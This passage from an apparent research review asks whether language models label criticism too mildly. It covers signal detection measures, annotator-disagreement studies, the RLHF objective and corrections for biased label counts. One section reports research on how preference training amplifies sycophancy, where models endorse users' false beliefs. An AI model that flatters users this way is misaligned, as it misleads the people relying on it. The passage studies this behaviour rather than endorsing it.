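Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same models again with different instructions. To score the result, they would need to distinguish a model that cannot recognise inflammatory language from one that recognises it but hesitates to use the label. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, does this with two numbers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to the question of when models should act, gives the formulas:

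d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate, which equals 1 minus the false benign rate, and FA is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the annotator tells the two classes apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the annotator needs before using the label, and a positive value means the annotator is reluctant to use it.

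When applied to the error rates in Kotte's audit of three small models, the formulas give all three a similar sensitivity across hate speech and offensive language, between 1.19 and 1.55. Their criteria range from −0.95 for Mistral on hate speech to 1.24 for Zephyr on offensive language. The models were therefore about equally able to recognise harmful tweets but differed greatly in how readily they labelled tweets as harmful. These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally within both classes, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for cases where it doesn't.

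A strict criterion can make a model seem less able to tell texts apart than it is. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot test in which four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Under each of five prompts, every model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one AI message and one human message between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. For the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 20% to 34%, which is worse than guessing and cannot result from a strict criterion.

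The control run should therefore collect confidence ratings as well as labels. It would use many more than 12 articles and three versions of the prompt: the original, one without the rule for unsure cases, and one that told the models to choose a polarising category when unsure. Experts would label the same passages under the same three sets of instructions. The main possible outcomes are:

| Result when the rule is removed | Likeliest explanation |
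|---|---|
| Recall and false alarms rise for every kind of polarising language, and inflammatory language catches up | The models were following the rule |
| Recall rises for other kinds but stays low for inflammatory language, although the confidence ratings rank those passages correctly | The models are reluctant to use that label |
| Recall stays low and the confidence ratings rank the passages poorly | The models don't recognise inflammatory language |
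| The experts' recall changes as much as the models' | The rule affects any annotator |

Only the second outcome would support the auditors' explanation, and even then the reluctance could come from another part of training. A weak response to the new prompts is quite possible, because none of Kotte's four prompts changed the direction of the larger errors.

### Trainees, a senior linguist and three models

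A low score against human labels may say more about the task than about the model. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks after training that lasted a semester. The students first decided whether a sentence was evaluative. If it was, they chose between Affect (the speaker's feelings), Judgement (of people and their behaviour) and Appreciation (of things and events). A senior linguist labelled about 440 of the sentences, and those labels served as the reference. The average alphas were:

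| Annotators compared | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Trainees and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B and senior linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

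All three models agreed with the senior linguist more closely than the trainees did on Affect, Judgement and Appreciation. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the trainees' scores measure agreement among three people at once, so disagreement between two trainees also lowers them. The trainees were also not native speakers of English, and the researchers suspect that some were tired or uninterested. Still, anyone who had used the trainees' labels as the reference would have counted many of the trainees' mistakes as errors by the models.

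The instructions may have mattered here too. Judging by the published scores on the first question, whether a sentence was evaluative, Qwen missed about 41% of the evaluative sentences and wrongly marked about 19% of the others. The prompt's line "If you are unsure, choose the more conservative option" may have contributed to this apparent neutrality bias, because a model could reasonably take "more conservative" to mean "not evaluative". Imamovic and colleagues attribute the missed cases to this caution, which they thought necessary to stop the models from inventing evidence.

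Another experiment fits that explanation. After the researchers trained Qwen on some of the senior linguist's labels, its recall on evaluative sentences rose from about 0.59 to 0.87, but its precision fell from about 0.82 to 0.69 and its accuracy rose only from 0.68 to 0.70. Qwen labelled more sentences as evaluative after the training, but it was not much better at telling which ones were.

The cautious instruction explains less about the second step. The researchers' printed prompts for choosing between the three categories do not include it, yet the models found only 16% to 22% of the sentences that judged people. They labelled many of the others as expressions of feeling. If a critic called the council dishonest and a model recorded only that the critic was upset, the results would omit the accusation. But Imamovic and colleagues' Judgement category covers both praise and blame, so their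 figures don't show whether the models missed criticism more often than praise.

### Ambiguous texts and plain mistakes

Finding out who is at fault when labels differ requires rereading the texts, which Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues did for film reviews in *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?* They had GPT-4o, an older model, label 150,030 sentences and phrases as positive, neutral or negative. For the human labels, they averaged the scores of at least three crowd workers per text and divided the scale into the same three classes.

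GPT-4o's errors tended to be too negative, the opposite of positive-tone bias. It labelled 25.1% of the neutral texts negative and only 6.9% positive. GPT-4o and the crowd gave opposite labels in 2,735 cases, and in 2,505 of those GPT-4o chose negative where the crowd had chosen positive.

The researchers then reread 457 of the texts to which GPT-4o and the crowd had given opposite labels. Where GPT-4o's label was more positive than the crowd's, they agreed with GPT-4o 71% of the time. An analyst who trusted the crowd would have counted 230 cases in which the model mislabelled a negative text as positive, but roughly 70% of those labels were not mistakes. Where GPT-4o's label was more negative, the researchers agreed with it only 18% of the time, so most of those cases were real errors by the model.

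The two percentages are not quite comparable. The researchers reread every case in which GPT-4o was kinder than the crowd, including many where the crowd's average score was barely low enough to count as negative. Of the cases in which GPT-4o was harsher, they reread only those with the highest crowd scores, where the crowd was least likely to be wrong.

Their examples suggest at least four sources of disagreement:

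| Text | Crowd | GPT-4o | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This one aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit" | Negative | Positive | Model missed the sarcasm |
| A joke that the only pain at the end of the film will be hunger | Negative | Positive | Crowd missed the joke |
| A remark that young viewers will probably enjoy the "sloppy slapstick comedy" | Negative | Positive | Text supports both readings |
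| "The video game is a lot more fun than the film" | Negative | Positive | Instructions did not name a target |

In the last example, the writer criticises the film by praising something else. GPT-4o had to classify the sentiment of the text without using outside context, and the prompt never mentioned the film. "Positive" is a poor description of the writer's opinion of the film, but GPT-4o was not asked for that opinion. An analyst would have the same problem with a comment that the old bus routes worked better than the new ones.

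Rereading hundreds of texts takes time, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a shortcut. It works for labels that form a scale, such as a rating from 1 to 4. A new pair of human annotators labels a small sample with the model's instructions, and the researchers count how often the pair and the model miss the reference label. They treat one-step errors, which suggest a blurred boundary, separately from larger ones, which suggest a misunderstood concept. For each kind, they estimate how much of the model's error comes from the task itself:

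task-driven error = model error × human error ÷ (human error + model error)

Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the model itself. On four educational tasks, such as rating how well a teacher's reply builds on a student's remark, the task-driven share differed by less than one percentage point between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, and better prompts barely changed it. They conclude that better models and prompts mostly reduce the model's own errors and cannot remove the ambiguity of the task.

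The formula produces part of this stability by itself. If human annotators misplace 20% of texts by one step and a model misplaces 30%, the formula attributes 12 points to the task and 18 to the model. If a better model misplaces only 20%, the split is 10 and 10. The model's share has fallen by eight points and the task's by two, whatever the real cause of the improvement. The formula also uses only overall rates, so it would give the same result if the humans and the model had misplaced completely different texts.

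A more basic problem for the dispute about kind readings is that the method measures how far a label is from the reference but not in which direction. A model that always rated hostile comments one step too mild would get the same result as one that always rated them one step too harsh. Keeping the sign of each difference would fix this without extra work.

Even this kind of estimate is impossible with only one human annotator. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (Oded, 2026), one person familiar with the conflict labelled 1,057 Reddit comments about the war in Gaza as pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined. GPT-4o mini matched 87% of the labels but used "undefined" slightly more often than the annotator did. The model may have a mild neutrality bias, or the annotator may have been quick to see a side in sarcastic and emotional comments, as the guidelines allowed. One published example of an undefined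 comment is "Hang on. Who are the good guys?", which another annotator could easily have read as taking a side.

### Random disagreement and errors in one direction

Human disagreement makes every comparison noisier, but noise alone should not make a model's errors fall mostly in one direction. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, for example, about 46% of the texts were hateful according to the human labels. When GPT-5 mini's hate speech labels differed from the human ones, GPT-5 mini's label was the harsher one 73% of the time. If random slips by the human labellers had been the only problem, that share would have been a little under half.

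This reply needs a qualification, because random coding errors can make a model look lenient when criticism is rare. If 100 of 1,000 comments are truly critical and human coders mislabel a random 10% of each kind, they will mark 90 of the critical comments and 90 of the others as critical. A model that labels every comment correctly will appear to miss half of the 180 comments they marked critical, for a false benign rate of 0.50. Its false alarm rate will be only 10 ÷ 820, or 0.01. By the usual definition, the model has a severe leniency bias even though it made no mistakes.

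A second human coder who also mislabels a random 10% of comments will seem to miss as many critical comments as the model does. On average, this coder will agree with only 90 of the first group's 180 critical labels. Researchers should therefore score a held-out human coder in the same way before calling a model lenient.

Yue made this comparison for toxic comments, and noise could not account for the result. A single human rater's false alarms rose slightly as harmless comments contained more instances of "you", while Claude Haiku's rose steeply. Random errors in the human labels would have made Haiku look too mild, because few of the comments in this collection were toxic, but Haiku flagged far too many. Haiku was also consistent, with only 2.4% of its flags changing when Yue had it label a sample a second time.

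Ambiguity differs from random noise because a model can resolve it the same way every time. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one meaning of a word that has several legitimate ones, such as "harmful". The model applies that meaning to every text it receives, whereas different people choose different meanings, and institutions usually have some procedure for contesting the choice.

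Sceptics can therefore be right about each label while the total is still wrong. Suppose 500 comments on the transport plan are questions like "Has anyone checked whether this scheme works at all?", and 40% of careful coders consider such questions critical. A model that labels all 500 neutral has given a defensible answer each time, but it has reported no criticism. A team of coders who divided the comments among themselves would have reported about 200 as critical. Researchers can measure that difference without deciding which reading is correct, as long as they keep each coder's labels rather than only the majority vote.

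## Whether training causes the error

If a model does label criticism too kindly, it may have learned a positive lean from the human writing it was first trained to predict, or developers may have taught it to prefer agreeable text during post-training. If post-training is the cause, developers could change what they reward. A lean learned from human writing would probably appear in every model trained on the same writing. The evidence for both causes is indirect, because most of it concerns what models write or how they rate events rather than how they label criticism.

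### The preference-training objective

A base model has only learned to predict text. If a user asks it for the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals, as Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Preference training follows, and Lambert describes this stage as largely about style. Many developers then add training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

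For preference training, developers usually build a reward model, a program that predicts how much people would like an answer. They then adjust the assistant to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

J = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)]

- x is the prompt and y is the answer that the assistant generates.
- r(x, y) is the reward, the score that the reward model gives the answer.
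- π(y | x) is the probability that the assistant now gives to that answer.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, normally a copy of the assistant from the end of supervised fine-tuning.
- β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of 10% and training has raised this to 40%. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.39, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.139. The average of this logarithm over the assistant's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the assistant has moved from the reference.

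The ideal solution has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp[r(x, y) ÷ β] ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every answer and the assistant barely changes. If β is small, the answers with the highest rewards get most of the probability. The penalty only pulls the assistant back towards the reference, so any new preference has to come from the reward.

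### How preference data can amplify agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this objective to work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic, which they define as more likely to endorse a user's false belief. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They divide the possible answers to a prompt into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Their argument has four steps:

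1. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model converts their choices into scores. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is 1 ÷ (1 + exp[r(y′) − r(y)]). An answer that wins 73% of the time therefore scores one point more than its rival.
2. For each pair of one endorsing and one correcting answer, the researchers take the log-odds that people prefer the endorsing one. The average over all such pairs measures the raters' bias.
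3. If the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, endorsing answers have a higher average reward whenever this bias is positive, and only then. The difference between the two average rewards is the reward gap, Δ.
4. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r ÷ β) and rescales, which favours the group with the higher rewards. When the penalty is strong enough to keep the changes small, the share of endorsing answers, p, changes by about p × (1 − p) × Δ ÷ β.

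Suppose the reference model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and every endorsing answer scores 0.1 more than every correcting one. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 2.72, which raises the share of endorsing answers to about 40%. If the reference model never endorsed the belief, the share would stay at zero, because this kind of training amplifies existing behaviour.

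The effect can fail to appear even when people favour the endorsing answer in most pairs. If they prefer it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the gap favours correction. Strong optimisation can also reverse the prediction, because a few answers with extreme rewards may then outweigh the averages.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more answers per prompt, sycophancy rose on prompts where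 endorsing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions also suggest that post-training amplifies an existing tendency. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies components that carry a user's stated opinion towards the answer. These components already exist in the base model, but the ten strongest early ones have more than twice the effect after post-training (0.116 against 0.051). *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that an internal signal linked to sycophancy is three to five times stronger after post-training. The exception was the base version of Qwen2.5. Its developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter its training text and write some of it, so a "base" model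 may already have learned from assistants.

### From agreement to milder labels

Sycophancy is agreement with the person who writes the prompt. When an analyst asks a model to label a resident's complaint about the transport plan, a sycophantic model should therefore produce the labels that the analyst, not the resident, seems to expect, whether mild or harsh. Laubrock found a related effect when models judged whether texts came from a person or an AI. When the prompt stated what share of the texts were AI-written, base models adjusted their judgements too little and most post-trained models adjusted them too much. A post-trained model might likewise overreact to a prompt that describes the plan as popular.

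The mathematics applies to any behaviour, however, including the choice of a milder label. If a model chooses between "critical" and "constructive suggestion", then:

odds of the milder label after training = odds before × exp[(r_mild − r_critical) ÷ β]

A reward gap that multiplies the odds by 2.72 would raise the probability of "constructive suggestion" from 40% to 64% for an ambiguous comment, but only from 1% to 2.7% for a plain attack. The mechanism would therefore mainly affect ambiguous comments like "Has anyone checked whether this scheme works at all?"

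Whether reward models prefer milder labels is unknown. Researchers could test this without training a model by giving a public reward model comments that human coders have marked critical, then comparing its scores for the label "critical" and for a milder label. Reward models could plausibly prefer the milder label if raters reward courtesy, but they could also favour the accurate one.

Preference training need not make labels milder when the reward favours correct ones. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) describes a model trained to detect polarising posts. In one example, chosen for illustration, the model missed the hostility in a post about a family argument over socialism after supervised fine-tuning, but labelled the post correctly after preference training on the same task. In *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (2025), preference training brought no improvement,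 with an F-score of 68.4 out of 100 against 69.5 for supervised fine-tuning.

Comparing finished assistants can't show whether training causes the error, because the assistants differ in too many ways. This limits the evidence from both the ranking of models by refusals and the contrast between Zephyr, which is lenient, and the two harsher models. Kotte describes Zephyr as heavily preference-optimised, which might explain its leniency, but treats the three models as "a practical contrast set" and not as a clean test of any one part of training.

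### Flatter summaries after preference training

The most detailed figures on preference training and tone come from *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026), by Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues. They trained two small, old models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, all with a clear positive or negative sentiment. They then used automatic classifiers to score the sentiment of the summaries. The variance of these scores was 0.210 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.121 after preference training with β at 0.1, a fall of 42%.

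Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If a harsh summary scores −0.8 and a glowing one +0.8, the average is 0 and the variance is 0.64. Halving both scores leaves the average at 0 but cuts the variance to 0.16. The text is flatter, and praise has weakened as much as criticism. Raising both scores by 0.1 instead would make the text more positive without changing the variance.

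The fall in variance is therefore evidence of neutral writing, not positive writing. Krasitskii and colleagues' tables don't include average sentiment, so they can't show whether the summaries also became more positive. Three human annotators compared 50 pairs and found the preference-trained summaries more neutral. In one example, a model drops the phrase "deeply concerning" and states only the facts. This kind of change would remove criticism from a summary without turning that criticism into a suggestion.

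#### Whether the penalty is to blame

Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the flattening mainly to the penalty. They argue that it suppresses rarer words, which often carry emotion, and they point out that the variance falls as β grows. They found the same pattern with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model:

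| β | Variance with a reward model | Variance with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.184 | not tested |
| 0.1 | 0.121 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 0.073 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | not tested | 0.141 |

This trend is the opposite of what the objective implies. A larger β should hold the trained model closer to the reference, which is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The variance of the trained model's summaries should therefore eventually rise back towards the reference model's 0.210, but in the table it moves further away. The penalty for departing from the more expressive reference model can't by itself make the text flatter than that model's.

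The reward could explain part of the pattern. Suppose most expressive summaries earned low rewards but a few earned very high ones. With a small β, the model would mostly produce summaries like those few, keeping the variance high, while with a somewhat larger β it would mostly produce flat ones. The flattening would then come from the reward, and a large enough penalty would still undo it. It is also possible that the reference model was not the one in the table, or that the code used β differently from the formula.

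The study's second argument for blaming the penalty is an estimate of how each part of the objective raised or lowered the probability of emotional words. According to Krasitskii and colleagues, the penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative effect. But in their table, each part's positive and negative shares add up to 1: 0.18 and 0.82 for the penalty, and 0.42 and 0.58 for the reward. So 82% is the share of the penalty's own effect that was negative, not the penalty's share of all the suppression. Their companion paper, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), puts the penalty's share of the total at 62% and the reward's at 28%.

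#### Whether the repair is 18–22%

Krasitskii and colleagues also tried a remedy, which was to relax the penalty for emotional words. They say that it reduced the drift towards neutral by 18.2% in a weaker version and 21.7% in a stronger one. The printed variances imply different figures:

| Calculation | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Variance after the remedy | 0.158 | 0.167 |
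| Gain over standard preference training (0.121) | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| Gain as a share of the variance lost (0.089) | 42% | 52% |
| Gain as a share of the original variance (0.210) | 17.6% | 21.9% |

The remedy worked about twice as well as the researchers say if it is judged by the share of the loss it recovered, which is the natural measure of a repair. The claimed percentages are close to, but not exactly, the gain as a share of the original variance. Weakening the penalty made the text more expressive, which fits the researchers' account. However, this result has the same problem as the trend with β, because a weaker penalty should let the model move further from the expressive reference.

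The fall in variance and the annotators' judgements are reasonable evidence that preference training flattened these summaries. The explanation is much weaker.

### Positive wording in human writing

People use positive words more often than negative ones. Researchers call this the Pollyanna hypothesis and have found the pattern in sources from books to Twitter. A model trained to predict human text could learn to treat favourable opinions as more likely, even before any post-training.

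Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, found the pattern even in negative English reviews of restaurants, films, hotels, products and research papers. In the reviews of research papers, negations came directly before positive words, as in "not clear" or "not convincing", about 20 times as often as before negative words.

But direct negation accounts for only 11.3% of the positive words. Critics can also reverse a positive word in other ways, as in "fail to support", or offer some real praise. Aithal and Tan ran a classifier on whole sentences and found that 65.1% of those with positive words in negative reviews were negative overall. The word lists may also exaggerate the positivity, because the people who rated each word might have imagined its most pleasant use.

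Positive vocabulary in the training text is not enough to make a model misread criticism. Judged by vocabulary alone, many of these reviews would seem more favourable than they are, but a model that predicts text well also learns how people use the words, including that "not convincing" usually introduces an objection.

An excess of supportive text in training could make a model misread ambiguous comments. Suppose critics are twice as likely as supporters to ask a particular sceptical question. If supporters outnumbered critics by three to one in the training text, the model might estimate a 40% chance that the question is critical. In a consultation with equal numbers of each, the correct figure would be 67%. The model would label the question as not critical because its training text had a larger share of supporters than the consultation. This mechanism is hypothetical, and Aithal and Tan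 did not test language models for it.

### Ratings of gains and losses

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When each sum came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine post-trained models gave stronger ratings to gains than to equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 or more at about +50 and equal losses at about −26. In an earlier experiment with the same design, people gave gains and losses roughly equally strong ratings.

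Marks and Vollberg suggest that post-training might inflate how good a gain sounds, or that the models might have learned the imbalance from human language. To separate the two, they looked at a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no post-training. It showed the imbalance too, with an estimated strength of 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses, so post-training is unlikely to be the only source.

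Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary, for good reasons. It comes from one base model, which the provider withdrew before the main experiment, and from an older prompt that had missing spaces and did not state the odds of winning. Only 62% of the simulated participants showed the imbalance. The experiment also had no post-trained version of the same model. The most similar post-trained model, the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, was the only one with a mixed result, rating small losses more strongly than small gains. So the data can't show whether post-training strengthens the imbalance, weakens it or has no effect.

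The imbalance also depended on the prompt format. When two of the models rated all the sums in a single prompt, it disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed slightly for Kimi K2.5. A fixed positive bias should have persisted. The models were also rating imagined feelings about money, and a model that understates the pain of a loss could still recognise a complaint about it.

### Before and after post-training

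Positive bias in human writing and preference training may cause the error together. Developers normally build a reward model from a language model, and the reward model inherits that model's biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares how reward models built on Gemma and Llama rank words for agency (such as achievement) and communion (such as friendship). The rankings became more alike early in training but never fully converged, and with one training method a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 human preferences. A positive bias in human writing could therefore pass into the reward model, and preference training could then amplify it in the language model.

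Supervised fine-tuning may also cause the error. According to Lambert, the roughly one million examples in Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, are mostly synthetic and come from assistants such as GPT-4o. A new model could pick up the agreeable tone of older assistants from these examples before any preference training.

Separating these routes requires testing the same model before and after each training stage. In the closest published test, Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions at telling AI-written German texts from human ones. With identical prompts, sensitivity (d′) was lower after post-training in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. In most of the models with published intermediate versions, the loss came during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training added little. For instance, OLMo 2's sensitivity on textbook summaries fell from −0.12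 to −0.50 after supervised fine-tuning and was −0.46 after preference training.

Simple classifiers could tell the two kinds of text apart using the models' internal states, both before and after post-training, so the models still had the information they needed. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a similar gap between internal states and output. When researchers pushed a model's internal state in a partisan direction, the base version wrote partisan text and the post-trained version wrote balanced text, even though the internal partisan score moved equally in both. A post-trained model might therefore represent a comment as hostile internally and still give it a milder label, though neither experiment tested this.

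Post-training can also correct a misreading. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The base version of Apertus 1.5 tended to rank false statements above true ones, with a sensitivity of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, it ranked them almost perfectly, with a sensitivity of 4.54. OLMo 2 improved from 0.80 to 3.36, while the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 made no such errors. Since critics often write phrases like "not convincing", some base models might misread criticism that their post-trained versions understand.

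A small part of the training data can change the direction of a model's judgements. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to 20,000 ordinary training conversations for OLMo 2. The model became better at recognising AI-written newspaper and textbook passages, but it ranked chat messages the wrong way round. If labels for criticism have a similar effect, training on one kind of text could make a model judge another kind too favourably or too harshly.

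No published study appears to have run the test that the dispute needs, in which one base model and its post-trained versions label the same critical texts. OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 would be suitable, because their developers have released a version from each stage. Researchers would give every version the same critical, supportive and neutral comments, which human coders had already labelled. The candidate causes predict different results for the critical comments:

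| Cause | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive lean in human writing | Too kind | Little change | Little change |
| Imitation of agreeable example answers | No lean | Too kind | Little change |
| Reward for agreeable answers | No lean | No lean | Too kind |

If the causes combine, a slight positive lean in the base model would grow at a later stage of training. Results on supportive comments would show whether the models' readings were becoming more positive or only more neutral.

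Base models are difficult to test because they often don't answer the question. The two Gemma 3 base models that Laubrock tested gave the words "True" and "False" a combined probability of only 18–32%, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities of the label words and discard models that rarely use them. The order of the options also affects the answers. When Laubrock asked OLMo 2's base model about the chat messages, it chose "AI" for 89% of them with one order and for none with the order reversed. Researchers who used only one order could mistake this effect for a positive or negative lean.

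## Correcting the labels and the findings drawn from them

An analyst can often correct a biased total without knowing why the model errs. The correction needs a hand-labelled sample, and it works only if the model's error rates are the same throughout the collection. Changes to the labelling might prevent some errors, but researchers have tested few of them on critical text.

### How errors change a finding

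Suppose 400 of 1,000 comments on the transport plan are critical, and a model has a false benign rate of 0.30 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. It correctly labels 280 of the critical comments and wrongly labels 30 of the other 600 as critical. It therefore labels 310 comments as critical, or 31% instead of the true 40%, although 85% of its labels are correct.

The same errors also distort comparisons. Here the model labels comments from two forums, one much more critical than the other:

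| Forum | Truly critical | Critical and labelled so | False alarms | Reported as critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 42% | 2% | 44% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 4% | 18% |

The gap between the forums shrinks from 40 points to 26. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the general rule:

reported gap = true gap × (1 − false benign rate − false alarm rate)

The gap would shrink even if the two error rates were equal. At 0.10 each, it would be 32 points. Fang and colleagues warn that labelling errors can weaken measured relationships in this way even when accuracy and agreement are high.

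A model biased toward positive readings can still overestimate the share of critical comments when criticism is rare. If it misses 30% of critical comments and wrongly labels 5% of the others as critical, it will label about 8% of comments as critical in a forum where only 5% are.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Measured against the results from human labels, the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest models' labels about half the time. The models' labels hid real differences more often than they created false ones, as one would expect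 if labelling errors make differences look smaller.

The study tested models that are now old, and it treated the human labels as correct. But in one task, even highly accurate labels (an F-score of 0.96) led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

### Recovering the true share

The correction reverses the arithmetic above. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Let p be the true share of critical comments, m the share that the model reports, b the false benign rate and f the false alarm rate. In these symbols, the earlier equation for the reported share is:

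m = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × f

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

m = f + p × (1 − b − f)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (m − f) ÷ (1 − b − f)

For the 1,000 comments, the formula gives (0.31 − 0.05) ÷ 0.65 = 0.40, which is the true share. It also corrects the reported shares for the two forums from 44% and 18% to their true values of 60% and 20%.

The correction can give an impossible result if the error rates come from a different kind of text. It would have put the share of harmful threads at about zero in the open-source projects and below zero in the companies if You and colleagues had applied it to Claude Sonnet 3.5's labels for code reviews. A negative share is a sign that the false alarm rate has changed, and reporting it as zero would hide that.

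The formula also fails if the model never uses the label. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The false benign rate was therefore 1 and the false alarm rate was 0, which makes the correction zero divided by zero.

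Even when the correction works, it fixes only the total. In the first example, it shows that the model undercounted critical comments by 90, but it can't identify the 120 that the model missed or the 30 that it wrongly flagged, so a council using the labels to reply to its critics would still leave some out and reply to some people who hadn't criticised it.

### Uncertainty from the hand-labelled sample

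In practice the analyst has to estimate both error rates from a hand-labelled sample, which adds uncertainty to the corrected share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance:

variance = [m(1 − m) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) ÷ n₀ + p² × b(1 − b) ÷ n₁] ÷ (1 − b − f)²

Here n is the number of comments the model labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of critical and non-critical comments in the hand-labelled sample. Dividing by (1 − b − f)² magnifies every source of uncertainty, so correcting a poor model's labels takes a much larger sample.

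If the analyst hand-labels 100 comments of each kind, the 95% interval for the corrected share runs from about 32% to 48%. The interval for the uncorrected share, 28% to 34%, is narrower but excludes the true 40%. Having the model label 50,000 comments instead of 1,000 narrows the corrected interval only to about 33–47%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the hand-labelled sample.

The analyst could instead hand-label 200 random comments and count the critical ones without using the model. That would also give an interval of about 33–47%, so the model adds nothing to this estimate. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a model with two equal error rates improves on a plain human count only if both are below about 15%. With rates of 10%, it helps only if between 17% and 83% of comments are critical. None of the seven models they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers met the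 formula's condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark.

A model is more useful when one hand-labelled sample can serve many forums. The 1978 correction makes this possible, which is an advantage over the simpler method of adding the sample's shortfall to every result. In the first example the shortfall is 9 points, so the simpler method would give 53% and 27% for the two forums instead of 60% and 20%. Lee and colleagues' simulations confirm that the correction remains unbiased when prevalence varies, as long as the error rates stay the same.

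How the analyst chooses the sample matters as much as its size. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, points out that the sampling method determines which error rates a sample can estimate. Suppose the analyst checks 100 comments that the model labelled critical and 100 that it did not. The model did not label most comments critical, so an evenly split sample contains too few of these comments and therefore too few of the model's misses. The false benign rate would appear to be 0.16 instead of 0.30, and the false alarm rate 0.10 instead of 0.05. Correcting with these rates would give a share of 28%, further from the truth than the original 31%.

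The solution is to weight each hand-labelled comment by the number of comments it represents, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends. In this example, each comment from the first group would count 3.1 times and each from the second 6.9 times.

Kotte suggests checking a model against 50 to 100 hand-labelled texts before using it on a whole collection. That is enough to expose a large bias but not to correct for it precisely. If 40 of the texts were critical and the model missed 12 of them, its actual false benign rate could easily be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.44.

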